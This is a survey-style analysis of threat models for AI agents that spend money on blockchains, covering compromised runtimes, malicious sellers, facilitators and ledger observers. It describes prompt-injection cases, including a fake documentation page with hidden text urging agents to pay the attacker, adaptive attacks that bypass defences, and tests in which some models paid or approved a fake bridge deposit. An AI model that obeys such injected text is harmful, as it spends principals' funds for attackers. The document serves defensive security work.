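# Threat models for AI agents that hold economic authority: compromised runtimes, malicious counterparties and on-chain observers

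## How software agents hold and spend money

An AI agent holds economic authority when it can spend its owner's money without a person approving each payment. Most such agents are programs built around a large language model, and many pay in digital dollars on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company runs. These agents are worth attacking because they control money and nobody can reverse a completed payment on the ledger. A threat model is an explicit account of what an attacker can do and what the defence assumes. *AESP* (Wang, 2026), a proposed protocol for keeping agents' spending under human control, has a threat model with three adversaries: one who has taken over the software the agent runs in, one who trades with the agent, and one who only reads the ledger. What each could gain depends on how the agent comes to hold money.

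### Agents, keys and accounts

A language model only produces text. It becomes an agent when a program, called the agent runtime, runs it in a loop. The runtime sends the model a task, and the model replies with a request to use a tool, such as searching the web, querying a database or making a payment. The runtime carries out the request and returns the result, and this repeats until the task ends. The person or organisation whose money the agent spends is the principal. *SoK* (Romandini, Mazzocca and colleagues, 2025) sorts blockchain agents by what the user gives them: a question, an instruction such as a currency swap, or a goal to pursue over many steps. It describes goal-pursuing agents as largely experimental in 2025 and warns that blockchain work often requires access to the user's private keys.

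*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes a blockchain as a system run by a group of computers that agree on the state of the ledger and execute programs known as smart contracts. Anyone can open an account and move funds without registering or showing identification, which suits software because it has no identity documents.

An account starts from a private key, a very large random number. Software computes a public key from the private key, and an address from the public key. The address is the string that other people pay into, and nobody can feasibly reverse these calculations to find the private key. Software also uses the private key to sign messages such as "pay 20 to this address". The signature is a short string that anyone can check against the account, but that only a holder of the key could have made. The computers on the network check the signature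 and nothing else about the sender. The component that holds the key and produces signatures is called the signer, and much of an agent's security depends on whether the signer is inside the agent runtime or somewhere else.

Agents usually hold and spend stablecoins, which are tokens designed to stay at one dollar. The leading one among agents is USDC, issued by Circle. USDC is a smart contract that contains a table of balances and the rules for changing it. The contract also lets an owner grant an allowance (also called a token approval), which permits another address to withdraw up to a stated amount from the owner's balance later without a new signature. Exchanges routinely rely on allowances. An unlimited allowance lets the approved address withdraw any USDC the account holds now or receives later, until the owner revokes it.

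In the simplest kind of account, whoever has the key can do everything. A smart-contract wallet adds code that checks each action before it runs. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Alqithami, 2026) describes how this works under ERC-4337, the most influential standard for such wallets on Ethereum. The agent assembles a request containing the wallet's address, the intended action and a signature. A service called a bundler packs several requests into one ordinary transaction and sends it to a shared contract, the EntryPoint. The EntryPoint calls the wallet's own validation function and runs the action only if validation succeeds. A principal can therefore give the agent a session key, a secondary key that works only until a certain date or only for certain recipients and sums, and can cancel it without moving the funds. Another contract can pay the network's transaction fee ("gas") for the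 agent. However, careless validation code can leave the agent with roughly as much power as the key to a simple account would.

A signed transaction takes effect some time after it leaves the signer. On Ethereum it commonly waits in the mempool, a public pool of pending transactions, where strangers can read it and place their own trades around it. This varies by chain. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (Ling, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats the chains that carry most web payments by agents as having no public mempool. Finality, the point after which the network will not reverse a transaction, also varies. Many agents use layer-2 chains, which execute transactions themselves and post the results to Ethereum in batches. A payment within such a chain may confirm quickly, but a withdrawal to Ethereum can take about seven days on one common design, which leaves time for someone to prove that a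 batch was wrong.

### One purchase, step by step

Suppose a small research firm gives an agent 5,000 USDC to buy data and API calls, meaning metered requests to other companies' software. The agent may spend at most 100 USDC per transaction, 500 per day, 2,000 per week and 5,000 per month. It may pay only ten listed recipients, only between 09:00 and 21:00, and it must leave at least 10 USDC in the account. The firm and its opening balance are invented, but the limits come from a reference policy that Wang wrote for testing. (Wang's policy also requires human review of a first payment and restricts the chains and transaction types.)

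Since 10 USDC must stay in the account, the agent can spend 4,990 in total, and the monthly cap has no effect unless the firm adds money. If the agent spent as fast as the rules allow, it would hit the weekly cap on the fourth day and reach the minimum balance on the sixteenth.

To buy a file of shipping prices for 20 USDC, the agent first observes by reading its task, its ledger balance and the seller's web page, all of which the model receives as text. It reasons from that text to work out, for example, which seller has the right file and whether the price is fair. It then plans the payment by writing out a recipient address and an amount. The amount must be in the token's smallest unit. USDC has six decimal places, so 20 USDC is written as 20,000,000, and one zero too many or too few changes the payment by a factor of ten.

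The authorisation step compares that proposal with the firm's rules. It checks that 20 is below 100, that the day's total stays under 500, that the seller is on the list and that the time is before 21:00. Enforcing these rules on an agent that an attacker controls is a separate problem. If the proposal passes, it moves to execution, where the signer signs the payment and a service submits it to the chain. In x402, the most widely used protocol for paying over the web, this service is called a facilitator, and it also verifies the signed payment. Alqithami adds a sixth stage, verification, in which the system confirms that the payment went through as intended.

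Before signing a transaction, an agent can discard a bad plan and try again, losing only some computing time. It cannot undo a payment after execution, which makes payments different from most other things that agents do with tools.

A program usually accesses another company's service with an API key, a password-like string that it sends with each request. The company checks the key against its own records each time, so it can restrict or revoke the key, and it can often repair the damage after misuse. Nobody keeps such a record for a private key. Alqithami describes the private key as a bearer asset, meaning that whoever possesses it has control. A principal who discovers that the key to an ordinary blockchain account has been stolen can only try to move the money to a new address before the thief does.

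An x402 payment in USDC typically uses EIP-3009, a token standard in which the payer signs a message that fixes the recipient, the amount, a one-time number and an expiry. Anyone who obtains that message can submit it while it remains valid, even if the agent has been stopped. Wang states that a freeze prevents new signatures but does not recall transactions the signer has already released, money in escrow, or allowances already granted.

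If the 20 USDC goes to the wrong address, the ledger still shows a valid payment. The recipient may choose to send it back. Circle can freeze USDC at an address, but a freeze does not return the money, and a principal is not entitled to one.

### Five ways to connect an agent to an account

Not every agent needs this much authority. Alqithami reviewed 317 works and found five patterns, ordered roughly by how much authority the agent has.

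| Pattern | What the agent may do | Where the main trust sits |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only analytics | Read the ledger and report on it | The integrity of the data |
| Simulation and intent generation | Propose a transaction and preview its effects; a person signs | The preview, and the person's understanding of it |
| Delegated execution | Act alone within narrow, revocable permissions | The correctness of those permissions |
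| Autonomous signing | Sign and submit with no approval of each action | The signing and policy infrastructure |
| Multi-agent workflows | Split proposing, checking and executing among several agents | The coordination and voting rules |

Even a read-only agent can cost its user money, since a false price in its data may lead the user into a bad trade. The risk increases much more in the move from intent generation, where a person signs each transaction, to delegated execution, where nobody does. Under delegated execution, the wallet's permissions can limit the principal's loss. If a wallet contract restricts a session key to 100 USDC a day, a hijacked agent can lose no more than that each day, whatever the model outputs. This protection depends on how precisely the permissions are written. Alqithami describes a rule that approves a contract as a destination without specifying which of its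 functions the agent may call, which can let the agent grant allowances the principal never intended.

The survey is less consistent about autonomous signing. In one passage, the pattern requires several layers of policy checks, trial runs before each signature and an immediate way to halt everything. In a later comparison, the same pattern has minimal limits on individual transactions and depends on the agent's design, testing and monitoring. The second design relies mostly on the model's own judgement to protect the account from attackers, so it seems better to treat it as a failure to build the pattern properly than as a version of it.

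Multi-agent workflows are supposed to remove the dependence on any one agent. One threat is collusion between the agents. Elsewhere in the survey, Alqithami raises another, which is that agents built on similar models may fail in similar ways. Three approvals from near-copies of one model could therefore provide little more assurance than one.

The research firm's purchasing agent falls between delegated execution and autonomous signing. Its authority is narrow and fixed in advance, but in Wang's design ordinary software, rather than the wallet contract, checks the limits before anything reaches the blockchain.

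### How much agents spend

By 2026, economic authority for agents was an ordinary product feature. Early that year, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase introduced agent wallets with built-in spending controls, according to Value the Markets' *Coinbase Launches Agentic.Market to Enhance Machine-to-Machine Payments*. In August, the expense-management company Ramp offered its more than 70,000 business customers agent wallets that spend USDC against company budgets, according to Solana Compass' *Solana claims top spot on x402*.

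Several protocols compete to carry agents' payments. Coinbase launched x402, which makes payment part of an ordinary web request, in May 2025. A foundation under the Linux Foundation took it over in July 2026 with 40 members, including Visa, Mastercard, Stripe and Google. Google's AP2 addresses a different problem, verifying that a user authorised an agent's purchase. The Machine Payments Protocol (MPP), from Stripe and the payments company Tempo, launched in mid-March 2026 and can settle in stablecoins or, according to OpenZeppelin (2026), in ordinary currency. According to the data company Dune, MPP's sessions feature lets an agent authorise a spending limit once and then stream small payments against it without a blockchain transaction for each. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* reports that MPP handled about $25,000 over some 115,000 transactions in its first few weeks.

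ACP, a protocol from OpenAI and Stripe, lets consumers buy from a merchant inside a conversation with a chat assistant. Visa has released a command-line tool that lets agents make card payments, and Dune reports that more than 20 European banks were piloting it.

*AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that the analytics firm Chainalysis counted more than 138 million x402 payments on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase incubated, up from about 1,500 in mid-2025. Over 87% of them were for less than 10 cents, and the fee on a card payment that small can exceed the price of the purchase. Developers put stablecoins into an agent's wallet, and the agent spends them as it works, without anyone approving each purchase. In late 2025, the median wallet made no payment until 73 days after it first received money. By the third quarter of 2026, that wait was down to 18 minutes.

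Most of those payments are probably not purchases by agents. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) traced 136.7 million x402 payments on Base, made between September 2025 and June 2026 and worth $44.1 million, to see whether the money ever reached anyone outside the payer's own group of linked wallets. It found that 21% of the payments were fictitious, meaning that a wallet paid itself or the money went round a closed loop. Another 64% stayed within one linked group, which may be deliberate inflation or just a platform's internal bookkeeping. Inflating the count costs the payer almost nothing because facilitators cover the gas, which came to about $356,000 for all the payments. At most $20.3 million of the total value could be genuine, because the rest was provably manufactured, and only $187,861 demonstrably went to a service that the researchers could name.

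*Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), an analysis for the blockchain-intelligence firm TRM Labs, examined buyers' behavior to estimate how much payment volume came from agents. Hodge started with $52.7 million on three chains and removed self-payments, bulk flows and sellers with fewer than ten customers, which left $25.6 million. Between 0.6% and 7.5% of that appeared to come from agents, or very roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million. The test assumes that agents pay varying prices while scripts repeat the same one, and Hodge concedes that it may miss single-purpose agents. The research firm's agent would count as a script if it called one data service at one price all month.

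Growth is also disputed. Chainalysis's head of research expects an exponential trend, but a cumulative count cannot show a decline, and Ling, Chen and colleagues found that monthly transactions peaked in late 2025 and then fell. It is also unclear whether agents need blockchains. Allen and colleagues, who are sympathetic to the idea, write that its supporters have shown it is feasible but have yet to make a quantitative case against centralised alternatives.

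Agents do have authority to spend money, but the sums are small. Hodge estimates that agents moved between $5,000 and $11,000 a month over x402 in 2026. A single purchasing agent that spent its full 5,000 USDC in a month would match the low end of that range. Most recorded payments are under 10 cents, which is a thousandth of that agent's limit of 100 USDC per transaction.

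## What a threat model states and how to list an adversary's powers

Whether the research firm's 5,000 USDC is safe depends on who attacks the agent and on what the firm assumes. A full threat model covers the people the defence protects, the assets they could lose, and the adversary's goal, knowledge and capabilities. It also covers the trust boundaries (points where data or authority passes between parts that deserve different amounts of trust), the assumptions, and the exclusions (attacks the defence does not try to stop).

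### The parts of a threat model

Buyers and sellers need protection from different things. Li, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol*, identify two ways a web payment can fail: the seller delivers without being paid, or the buyer pays and receives nothing. A buyer who reuses one payment to collect many files causes the first failure. The seller's threat model must include this attack, but the research firm's can omit it because the attack costs the firm nothing.

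Alqithami's list of assets includes money, the power to sign, the spending limits and permissions, the agent's memory and plans, and the logs and transaction previews that people use to notice trouble. The runtime often holds other secrets too, such as API keys and the credentials for sending alerts. A thief who steals the alert credentials may be able to keep the firm from noticing a theft of money.

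The adversary's goal matters because a defence can work against one goal but not another. The firm's list of ten recipients stops a thief who cannot receive money at any of those addresses, but it doesn't stop someone who only wants the firm to waste its budget. The adversary's knowledge also matters. Wang notes that an attacker who knows the agent's operating hours can queue payments for the moment those hours begin. Five payments of 100 USDC at 09:00 would use up the firm's daily limit before anyone could react.

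The adversary's capabilities need the most care. *CONTINUITY* (2026), a proposal for linking the security controls around an agent, gives a good example of how to list them. Its adversary controls everything that arrives from web pages, emails, documents, tools and other agents, and can make the model request any operation with any destination. The adversary can also misuse the keys of some compromised components, but cannot forge a signature without the key, break the hash function, or directly modify the verifier that checks each request. The main technique is prompt injection, in which the attacker places text where the agent will read it and the agent treats it as an instruction. This list of capabilities applies however the attacker words that text.

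Alqithami finds that incidents cluster at five trust boundaries: (1) between the user interface and the agent, (2) between the runtime and the model provider, (3) between the agent and its outside tools and data, (4) between the agent and the signer, and (5) along a transaction's path to the blockchain. The firm's agent crosses the third when it reads a seller's page and the fourth when it requests a signature.

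Assumptions and exclusions can be hard to tell apart. Wang assumes mandatory mediation, meaning no request can reach the signer except through the policy gate, a deterministic check outside the model. Wang excludes several attacks, including the takeover of the principal's phone, but states that every guarantee fails if an attacker controls that phone. Excluding this attack therefore means assuming the phone is safe, and it seems wise to read most exclusions this way.

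Two threat models can also use the same words for very different situations. *Taming OpenClaw* (2026), an analysis of threats to an open-source agent, assumes that the agent's core software, the operating system and the model can be trusted, and concentrates on malicious input from outside. Wang assumes that the attacker can control the whole runtime, and that only the signer, the policy gate and whatever isolates them can be trusted. A defence that works under the OpenClaw assumptions may give no protection against an intruder who controls the runtime.

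### Writing a guarantee as a conditional

A security guarantee has the form "under assumptions S, an adversary with capabilities C cannot cause a loss above L, except with probability e."

For the firm, let C be full control of the agent runtime. S then has to include mandatory mediation and three other conditions: the attacker cannot change the spending limits or the counters that track them, people reject any improper request the gate sends them for review, and the firm notices the attack and freezes the agent within some stated time. L depends on that time. It is 500 USDC if the firm freezes the agent within a day, 1,500 within three days, 2,000 within a week, and 4,990 if it never does. These are all in-policy losses, meaning that each transaction satisfies the rules.

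The probability e is the negligible chance that someone forges a signature or otherwise breaks the cryptography. It does not include the chance that an assumption in S is false, so a guarantee can have a tiny e and still be unreliable. For example, the developers may have accidentally left the signer open to the runtime.

Li and colleagues prove a guarantee of this form for sellers. A blockchain occasionally replaces its most recent blocks, which can erase a payment after the seller has delivered. A cautious seller therefore waits until the facilitator reports that the payment has k confirmations, which are blocks that bury it deeper in the chain. The theorem assumes that the facilitator is honest, that a replacement reaching k blocks deep has probability at most ε(k), and that such replacements do not depend on the web traffic or the facilitator's state. Under these assumptions, the chance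 of an unpaid delivery is at most ε(k), even if an adversary delays network messages, controls any number of buyers and interferes with pending transactions.

If ε(k) falls exponentially, as e^(−αk) for some constant α that depends on the chain, then waiting for k = (λ + 1) ln 2 / α blocks, rounded up, brings the chance below 2^(−λ). For example, if α is 1 (an invented value) and the seller wants a risk of about one in a million (λ = 20), the seller must wait for 15 blocks, or 30 seconds on a chain with two-second blocks.

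A second theorem covers the case where an assumption is false. If the facilitator reports payments as final too early with probability μ, the chance of failure is at least μ times the probability of a replacement. If μ is 10% and the probability of a replacement is 1%, the chance of failure is at least one in a thousand. The seller cannot fix this by asking for more confirmations, because the facilitator counts them.

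### How the adversary behaves

A passive adversary only watches, while an active one sends, changes or withholds something. The on-chain observer is passive by definition. Cryptographers draw a similar line between participants in a protocol. An honest-but-curious participant follows every rule but records what it sees and tries to learn from it, whereas a malicious participant may break any rule. Between these is the covert participant, who may cheat but faces a known chance of detection. This probably best describes a seller with a reputation to protect.

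Li and colleagues assume that sellers are honest but curious, yet two of their attacks involve a dishonest seller. In one, the seller can take the payment and deliver nothing. In the other, it plants misleading listings to attract agents. They later exclude fully malicious sellers from the paper's scope, so although the attacks are still real, the theorems do not cover the sellers who would carry them out.

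The word "adaptive" has two meanings. In cryptography, a static (or fixed) adversary controls the same parties throughout, while an adaptive one chooses which parties to take over as the protocol runs. In work on prompt injection, a static attack uses text written without reference to the defence, while an adaptive attacker revises the text after seeing how a particular defence responds.

This second distinction greatly affects measured security. Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, used adaptive attacks to bypass 12 defences against prompt injection and jailbreaking (persuading a model to ignore its safety rules). The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most had shown near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. The gaps were smaller in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled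 Task Alignment* (2026). On Qwen3-4B, a small model, the best static attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and the best adaptive attack succeeded 41.8% of the time. On a Llama model, the gap was 11.5 percentage points.

*RAISED* (2026), a method for training agents to resist injection, claims robustness only to static attacks. The paper also reports tests with an adaptive attack tool, but in most configurations the tool never succeeded, so it had nothing to learn from. The paper does not treat that failure as evidence of robustness. Someone trying to steal money has every reason to adapt, so a firm should expect the true risk to be higher than a static result suggests.

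### Three ways to list adversaries

Software engineers often begin with STRIDE, a checklist of six kinds of threat: spoofing an identity, tampering with data, repudiation (denying an action afterwards), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege. Alqithami considers STRIDE useful for breadth but says it is not specific enough about the attacks that matter most here, which steer the agent's decisions, corrupt what it learns through its tools, or exploit the visibility and order of transactions.

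The criticism is strongest for attacks that exploit the order of transactions. A trader can read a pending exchange in a public mempool and trade around it without impersonating anyone, altering data or gaining privileges. The criticism is weaker for attacks on the model, because others have extended the checklist to cover them. *STRIDE-AI* (2026) counts jailbreaking as elevation of privilege, and *ASTRIDE* (2025) adds a seventh category for attacks specific to AI agents.

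Alqithami's list starts from assets and trust boundaries and has five types of adversary: traders who profit from the order of transactions, remote attackers who break into the software, people who falsify the agent's tools and data, malicious or compromised contracts and websites, and insiders at the companies that operate the system.

The survey also gives two different lists of seven attack classes, one in the text and one in a table. Both include manipulating the model, falsifying its data, stealing keys, exploiting the order of transactions, and collusion among agents. The text adds attacks that get around the spending policy and attacks by malicious contracts. The table instead adds software that changes a transaction between preview and signature, and the reuse of old signed messages. Together the lists contain nine classes. The detailed discussion follows the table, so it has no separate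 class for a badly written allowlist.

Li and colleagues assign capabilities to parts of the system rather than to types of people. Their five domains are the network, the client (the buyer's software), the facilitator, the blockchain and the server (the seller's). A network adversary, for example, can delay, drop, reorder or replay messages. An attacker may control one or more domains and has every capability assigned to them. This gives 31 possible attackers, and Li and colleagues can specify exactly which ones a theorem covers. The theorem on confirmations covers attackers that control any combination of the network, client and blockchain.

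The method depends on precise definitions, but the paper does not always follow its own definitions. Its network adversary cannot read messages, because they are encrypted, yet in one attack a network observer copies a signed payment. The observer could do this only where an intermediary decrypts the traffic, and such an intermediary arguably needs its own domain.

Wang describes three adversaries. The compromised agent can call any function available to it and request any payment. The malicious counterparty can manipulate a negotiation, deny having made an agreement, or exploit the timing of escrow. The on-chain observer tries to link payments to one owner. Each adversary corresponds to a defence in AESP, which makes the list easy to use. However, attackers that AESP has no defence against appear only among the exclusions or not at all.

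| Where the adversary acts | Alqithami | Li and colleagues | Wang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text and data the agent reads | Tool and data-source manipulators | No domain, but one attack uses false listings | One way to compromise the agent |
| Agent runtime | Remote attackers | Client, as a cheat and not as a victim | Compromised agent |
| Seller or contract | Malicious or compromised protocols | Server, honest but curious | Malicious counterparty |
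| Facilitator or other operator | Insiders and operators | Facilitator | Excluded with the settlement layer |
| Messages in transit | No separate type | Network | Not listed |
| Pending transactions | Economic adversaries | Blockchain | Not listed |
| History of the ledger | Not listed | Not listed | On-chain observer |
| The principal's staff and devices | Insiders, in part | Not listed | Excluded |

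None of the lists would be enough for the research firm. Alqithami's list omits an ordinary seller who takes 20 USDC and sends a useless file, since its malicious counterparties are contracts and fake websites. Li and colleagues treat a corrupted client as someone who cheats sellers, so their list omits an adversary who turns the client against its own principal. Wang's list would lead the firm to overlook the facilitator, which handles every payment the firm makes.

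### A procedure, applied to the research firm

A more reliable way to build the list is to follow one purchase from the first web page to the settled payment and mark each trust boundary it crosses. At each boundary, the analyst records who could be on the other side and whether they can read, propose, alter, delay or sign anything. For each adversary, the analyst then records the assumption that limits the damage and estimates the loss if that assumption is false.

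The table below does this for the research firm. Its assumptions are that the blockchain and the USDC contract work properly, that someone has already approved the agent's first payment, and that the agent makes only fixed payments in USDC. Losses are in USDC.

| Adversary | What it can do | Assumption that limits the loss | Loss while it holds | Loss if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author of a web page the agent reads | Alter that page; propose any payment through the model; sign nothing | Every request passes the policy gate | 500 a day, to listed recipients only | 5,000 |
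| Intruder in the runtime | Read all the agent sees; propose any payment; alter memory and logs; delay requests; sign nothing | The runtime cannot reach the signer, the limits or the counters | 500 a day, up to 4,990 | 5,000 |
| Listed seller | Read orders; propose prices; alter or delay the goods; sign only for itself | Someone checks each delivery before the next payment | One payment, at most 100 | 500 a day |
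| Facilitator | Read signed payments; delay or withhold them | The signature fixes the recipient and the amount | 20, for a file the firm pays for and never gets | 5,000 |
| Attacker on the network | Delay, drop or replay messages | Encryption protects messages all the way to the seller | 20, if the seller's reply never arrives | 500 a day, since the attacker can now rewrite pages |
| On-chain observer | Read every sender, recipient, amount and time | Nobody connects the address with the firm | Nothing | The firm's suppliers, spending and balance become known |
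| Holder of the approver's phone | Read review requests; sign approvals and new limits in the firm's name | The phone stays in the right hands | Nothing | 5,000 |
| Listed seller who also injects instructions | Everything the page author and the seller can do | Every request passes the policy gate | 500 a day, all to the attacker | 5,000 |
| Intruder in the runtime who also blocks alerts | Everything the intruder can do; delay the firm's discovery of the theft | The firm checks the ledger itself every day | 500 | 4,990 |

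The table has no row for a trader who watches pending transactions, because a fixed payment in a stablecoin gives them nothing to exploit. The firm would need to add this row if it later allowed the agent to exchange tokens. The figures are upper limits on what the rules permit, and an attacker who has to persuade the model to make each payment might get far less than 500 a day.

### When adversaries combine

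The last two rows show why a threat model should also consider attackers in combination. Li and colleagues combine capabilities by union, but the resulting loss can exceed the sum of the separate losses. If the firm responds to alerts within a day, an intruder in the runtime can take 500 USDC, and someone who can only block alerts can take nothing. Together they can take 4,990 USDC. This combination is quite likely because the runtime often holds the credentials for sending alerts, in which case one break-in provides both capabilities. The firm's best protection is to read its balance directly from the public ledger, which the intruder cannot alter.

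A seller who injects instructions costs the firm no more per day than any other author of a malicious page. The allowlist removes the motive for most attackers, who gain nothing by taking over the agent because it can pay only the ten listed recipients. A listed seller still has a motive, because it can write instructions into its own product page and receive the payments itself.

Some combinations of adversaries need no active attack. An honest-but-curious seller may know the firm's name from an order and its blockchain address from the payment. An on-chain observer who gets that pair from the seller can read the rest of the firm's purchases from the ledger. Collusion between a seller and a facilitator is a harder problem. Li and colleagues leave it out of scope, but suggest that a defence would probably require receipts that the buyer can see, or a check of the blockchain that does not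 rely on the facilitator.

The seven single adversaries in the table can combine in 120 ways, too many for most firms to examine. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Autonomous LLM Agents in Agentic Commerce*, offer a shorter method. They divide the system into eight layers, including reasoning, tools, custody of keys, and settlement. For each ordered pair, they ask whether an attacker who compromises the first layer can cause harm in the second while bypassing the second layer's own defences. Eight layers give 56 ordered pairs, and the analysis identified 12 routes of attack, such as from a prompt to a transaction or from a tool to the model's reasoning. The paper marks three of the 12 as more speculative because they have little direct evidence. Examining layers in pairs may miss an attack that needs three simultaneous failures.

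### Whether such a list can be complete

No one can show that a list of attacks is complete, and past lists suggest that none is. Cryptographers have long used the Dolev–Yao model, which avoids listing network attacks by assuming the adversary can intercept, modify, replay and inject any message. *AgentRFC* (2026), a study of agent protocols, extends the model with three capabilities it lacked: prompt injection, false claims about what a tool or agent may do, and passing on more authority than the original grant allowed.

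Prompt injection makes the problem worse. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that a language model has no built-in distinction between instructions and data. An attacker can also rephrase a malicious instruction in endlessly many ways, so a filter for known bad phrases will always miss some malicious instructions. The article compares the model to a confused deputy, a program that an attacker tricks into using authority the attacker lacks. Other confused deputies can be fixed, but David C argues that a language model is "inherently confusable". The article advises assuming that an attacker can use any tool the model can, and constraining the system's actions with deterministic safeguards.

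A defender can limit effects without listing their causes. The policy gate can refuse a payment of 3,000 USDC regardless of why the model proposed it. The available experiments support this approach. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes more than 20,000 attacks in which an adaptive attacker tried to extract secrets from models with nine defences. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, while a filter in ordinary code leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports a similar but less absolute result. A purpose-built injection detector that had stopped every static attack on one model let 28% of adaptive attacks through, while some defences built into the surrounding system still gave protection.

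The evidence on payments is thinner. In *Proof-Gated Signing* (2026), two Claude models each operated a wallet through ten tasks, six of which contained injected instructions. Most of the injections failed because the models ignored or declined them. However, both models proposed a deposit to a fake bridge (a bridge is a service that moves tokens between blockchains). A simple allowlist blocked the deposit, as did the paper's own transaction check, but two versions of an AI judge approved a scripted equivalent. This is one transaction in a small test, and the researchers had told the models they were on a test network, which may have made them more careful.

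Limiting effects also requires a list, in this case of the ways value can leave the account. A rule that counted only transfers would record no loss when the agent granted an unlimited allowance, even though the recipient could empty the account later. This list is much shorter than a list of possible deceptions because the signer can produce only certain kinds of message. The gate can refuse any kind it does not recognise, but it cannot judge whether a purchase is worthwhile. For example, it can confirm that a payment is under 100 USDC and goes to a listed seller, but not that the firm needs the file.

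A bigger weakness is that the limit may be too high to be useful. If nobody checks the account, the firm's rules protect only 10 of its 5,000 USDC, so the firm still depends on the model resisting most attacks and on someone noticing the rest. The firm could instead keep 510 USDC in the account and add more by hand. Provided it revokes any allowances before adding money, the most it could lose between deposits is 500 USDC if the policy gate works and 510 if the gate fails completely. But someone would have to make a deposit after every 500 USDC of spending, which could mean every day for a busy agent.

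## Compromised runtimes

A "compromised agent" can mean one that has read a single dishonest web page or one whose private key a thief has copied. The research firm might lose nothing in the first case but could lose all 5,000 USDC within minutes in the second. A threat model therefore has to specify how much of the agent the attacker controls.

### Four degrees of control

An attacker with input control writes some of what the agent reads, such as a web page, an email or a tool's output. The model still produces every request and may not act on the attacker's text, so the attacker cannot guarantee any payment.

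An attacker with request control chooses every request the agent makes, including the recipient, amount and time of each payment, so the model's judgement no longer protects the firm. The attacker still cannot sign anything, and each request has to pass the policy gate.

An intruder who controls the host also controls the agent runtime, the running program that operates the agent. The intruder can read orders and API keys, rewrite the agent's memory and logs, and disable any check that runs inside the same program. ElizaOS, an open-source framework for blockchain agents, has a check that might be exposed in this way. According to Romandini and colleagues, the framework computes a trust score for each proposed transaction from market conditions and the token's performance, and blocks transactions that score below a set threshold. The check is in the same software layer as the agent's planning,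 so an intruder there could probably lower the threshold.

An attacker with key control doesn't need the agent. A thief who has copied the key can sign on another computer even after the firm has shut the agent down. Thefts from cross-chain bridges give some idea of the possible losses. *Attack Patterns in Cross-chain Bridges* (2026) attributes 13 incidents and $1,072.3 million in losses to stolen credentials, which is 27% of the incidents it studied and 40% of the money. The thieves needed no flaw in the bridges' code because the bridges accepted their valid signatures. The median loss was $10.7 million, so a few very large thefts account for most of the total.

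The table applies these degrees to the firm, with losses in USDC.

| The attacker controls | What this adds | What still limits the loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some inputs | A chance to influence the model | The model's resistance, then the policy gate | 500 a day, if the model always complies |
| Every request | A free choice of recipient, amount and time | The policy gate | 500 a day |
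| The host program | Secrets, memory, logs, alerts and any check inside the program | A gate and signer outside the program | 500 a day, or 5,000 at once if the signer is inside |
| The key | Valid signatures without the agent | Limits in the wallet contract, if it has any | 5,000 at once |

The last row assumes an ordinary key. A thief who steals a session key is still bound by the wallet contract's limits on it.

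Many designs, including Wang's and *CONTINUITY*, assume request control. This assumption lets a designer state a guarantee without mentioning the model. Let R be any sequence of payment requests, and let A(R) be the total that the policy gate approves from R in one day. If the gate works, A(R) ≤ 500 for every R.

Input control is a weaker assumption but harder to use, because the designer has to estimate how often the model will obey a malicious page, and that estimate goes out of date with every new model and every new attack. Key control is too strong an assumption, since it leaves a policy gate outside the wallet with nothing to protect. Host control is a reasonable alternative, and Wang's design allows for it. If the gate and signer are outside the runtime, an intruder with host control can spend no more per day than one with request control. But the intruder can still steal secrets and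 hide the theft, which a guarantee about spending doesn't cover.

The main objection to assuming request control is that it's pessimistic. A firm that plans for the worst possible R has to set its limits low enough to survive it, even if a good model would almost never produce that R. How much pessimism makes sense depends on how attackers actually get in.

### Instructions and lies on web pages

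An attacker can inject prompts directly, by talking to the agent (for instance through a customer-service chat), or indirectly, by putting text in something the agent will fetch while it works for someone else. The research firm's agent takes orders only from staff, so indirect injection is the greater danger. It also seems harder to resist. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that direct attacks on GPT-5.6 rarely succeeded in OpenAI's tests, but attacks through tools and outside content succeeded more often.

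Attackers already use indirect injection to ask for money. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, a July 2026 report from the security company Zscaler, describes a web page that posed as documentation for a Python library. The attacker filled the page with keywords so it would rank highly when a developer, or a developer's agent, searched for help with an error. Hidden text and search-engine metadata presented a $3 licence as the solution. A buyer could pay by card or send about 0.0012 ETH (Ethereum's own currency) to the attacker's address. A buyer who paid in ETH got a fake API key. Zscaler traced ten code repositories to the same attacker, each of which linked to a similar site.

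Zscaler built an agent with browsing and payment tools and ran it with 26 models in a sandbox that held no real money. The agent made the payment with four of them: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.2 90B Vision, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. That is 15% of the models, but it is not an attack success rate, because it does not measure how often each model would pay. Zscaler also set no spending limit and told the agent to operate independently, both of which probably made payment more likely.

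Human developers who opened the page saw the same two ways to pay. This matters because the scam depends partly on a lie about what the library costs, which is not an instruction. A model that perfectly separated instructions from data could still treat the licence as necessary and buy it.

Amit Banker, Zscaler's director of security research, told SC Media that the attacker may have picked amounts of $1 to $5 to stay well within agents' usual spending limits. The research firm's limit of 100 USDC per transaction would not stop a $3 payment, but its list of ten recipients would, as long as the agent had no other way to pay.

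Zscaler found a second site, which imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and contained hidden text that described the fake as the official address. No model accepted the fake when Zscaler also supplied the real site. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake in one test and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in another. A principal can therefore reduce this risk with little effort by giving the agent the correct addresses in advance.

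### How often injection succeeds

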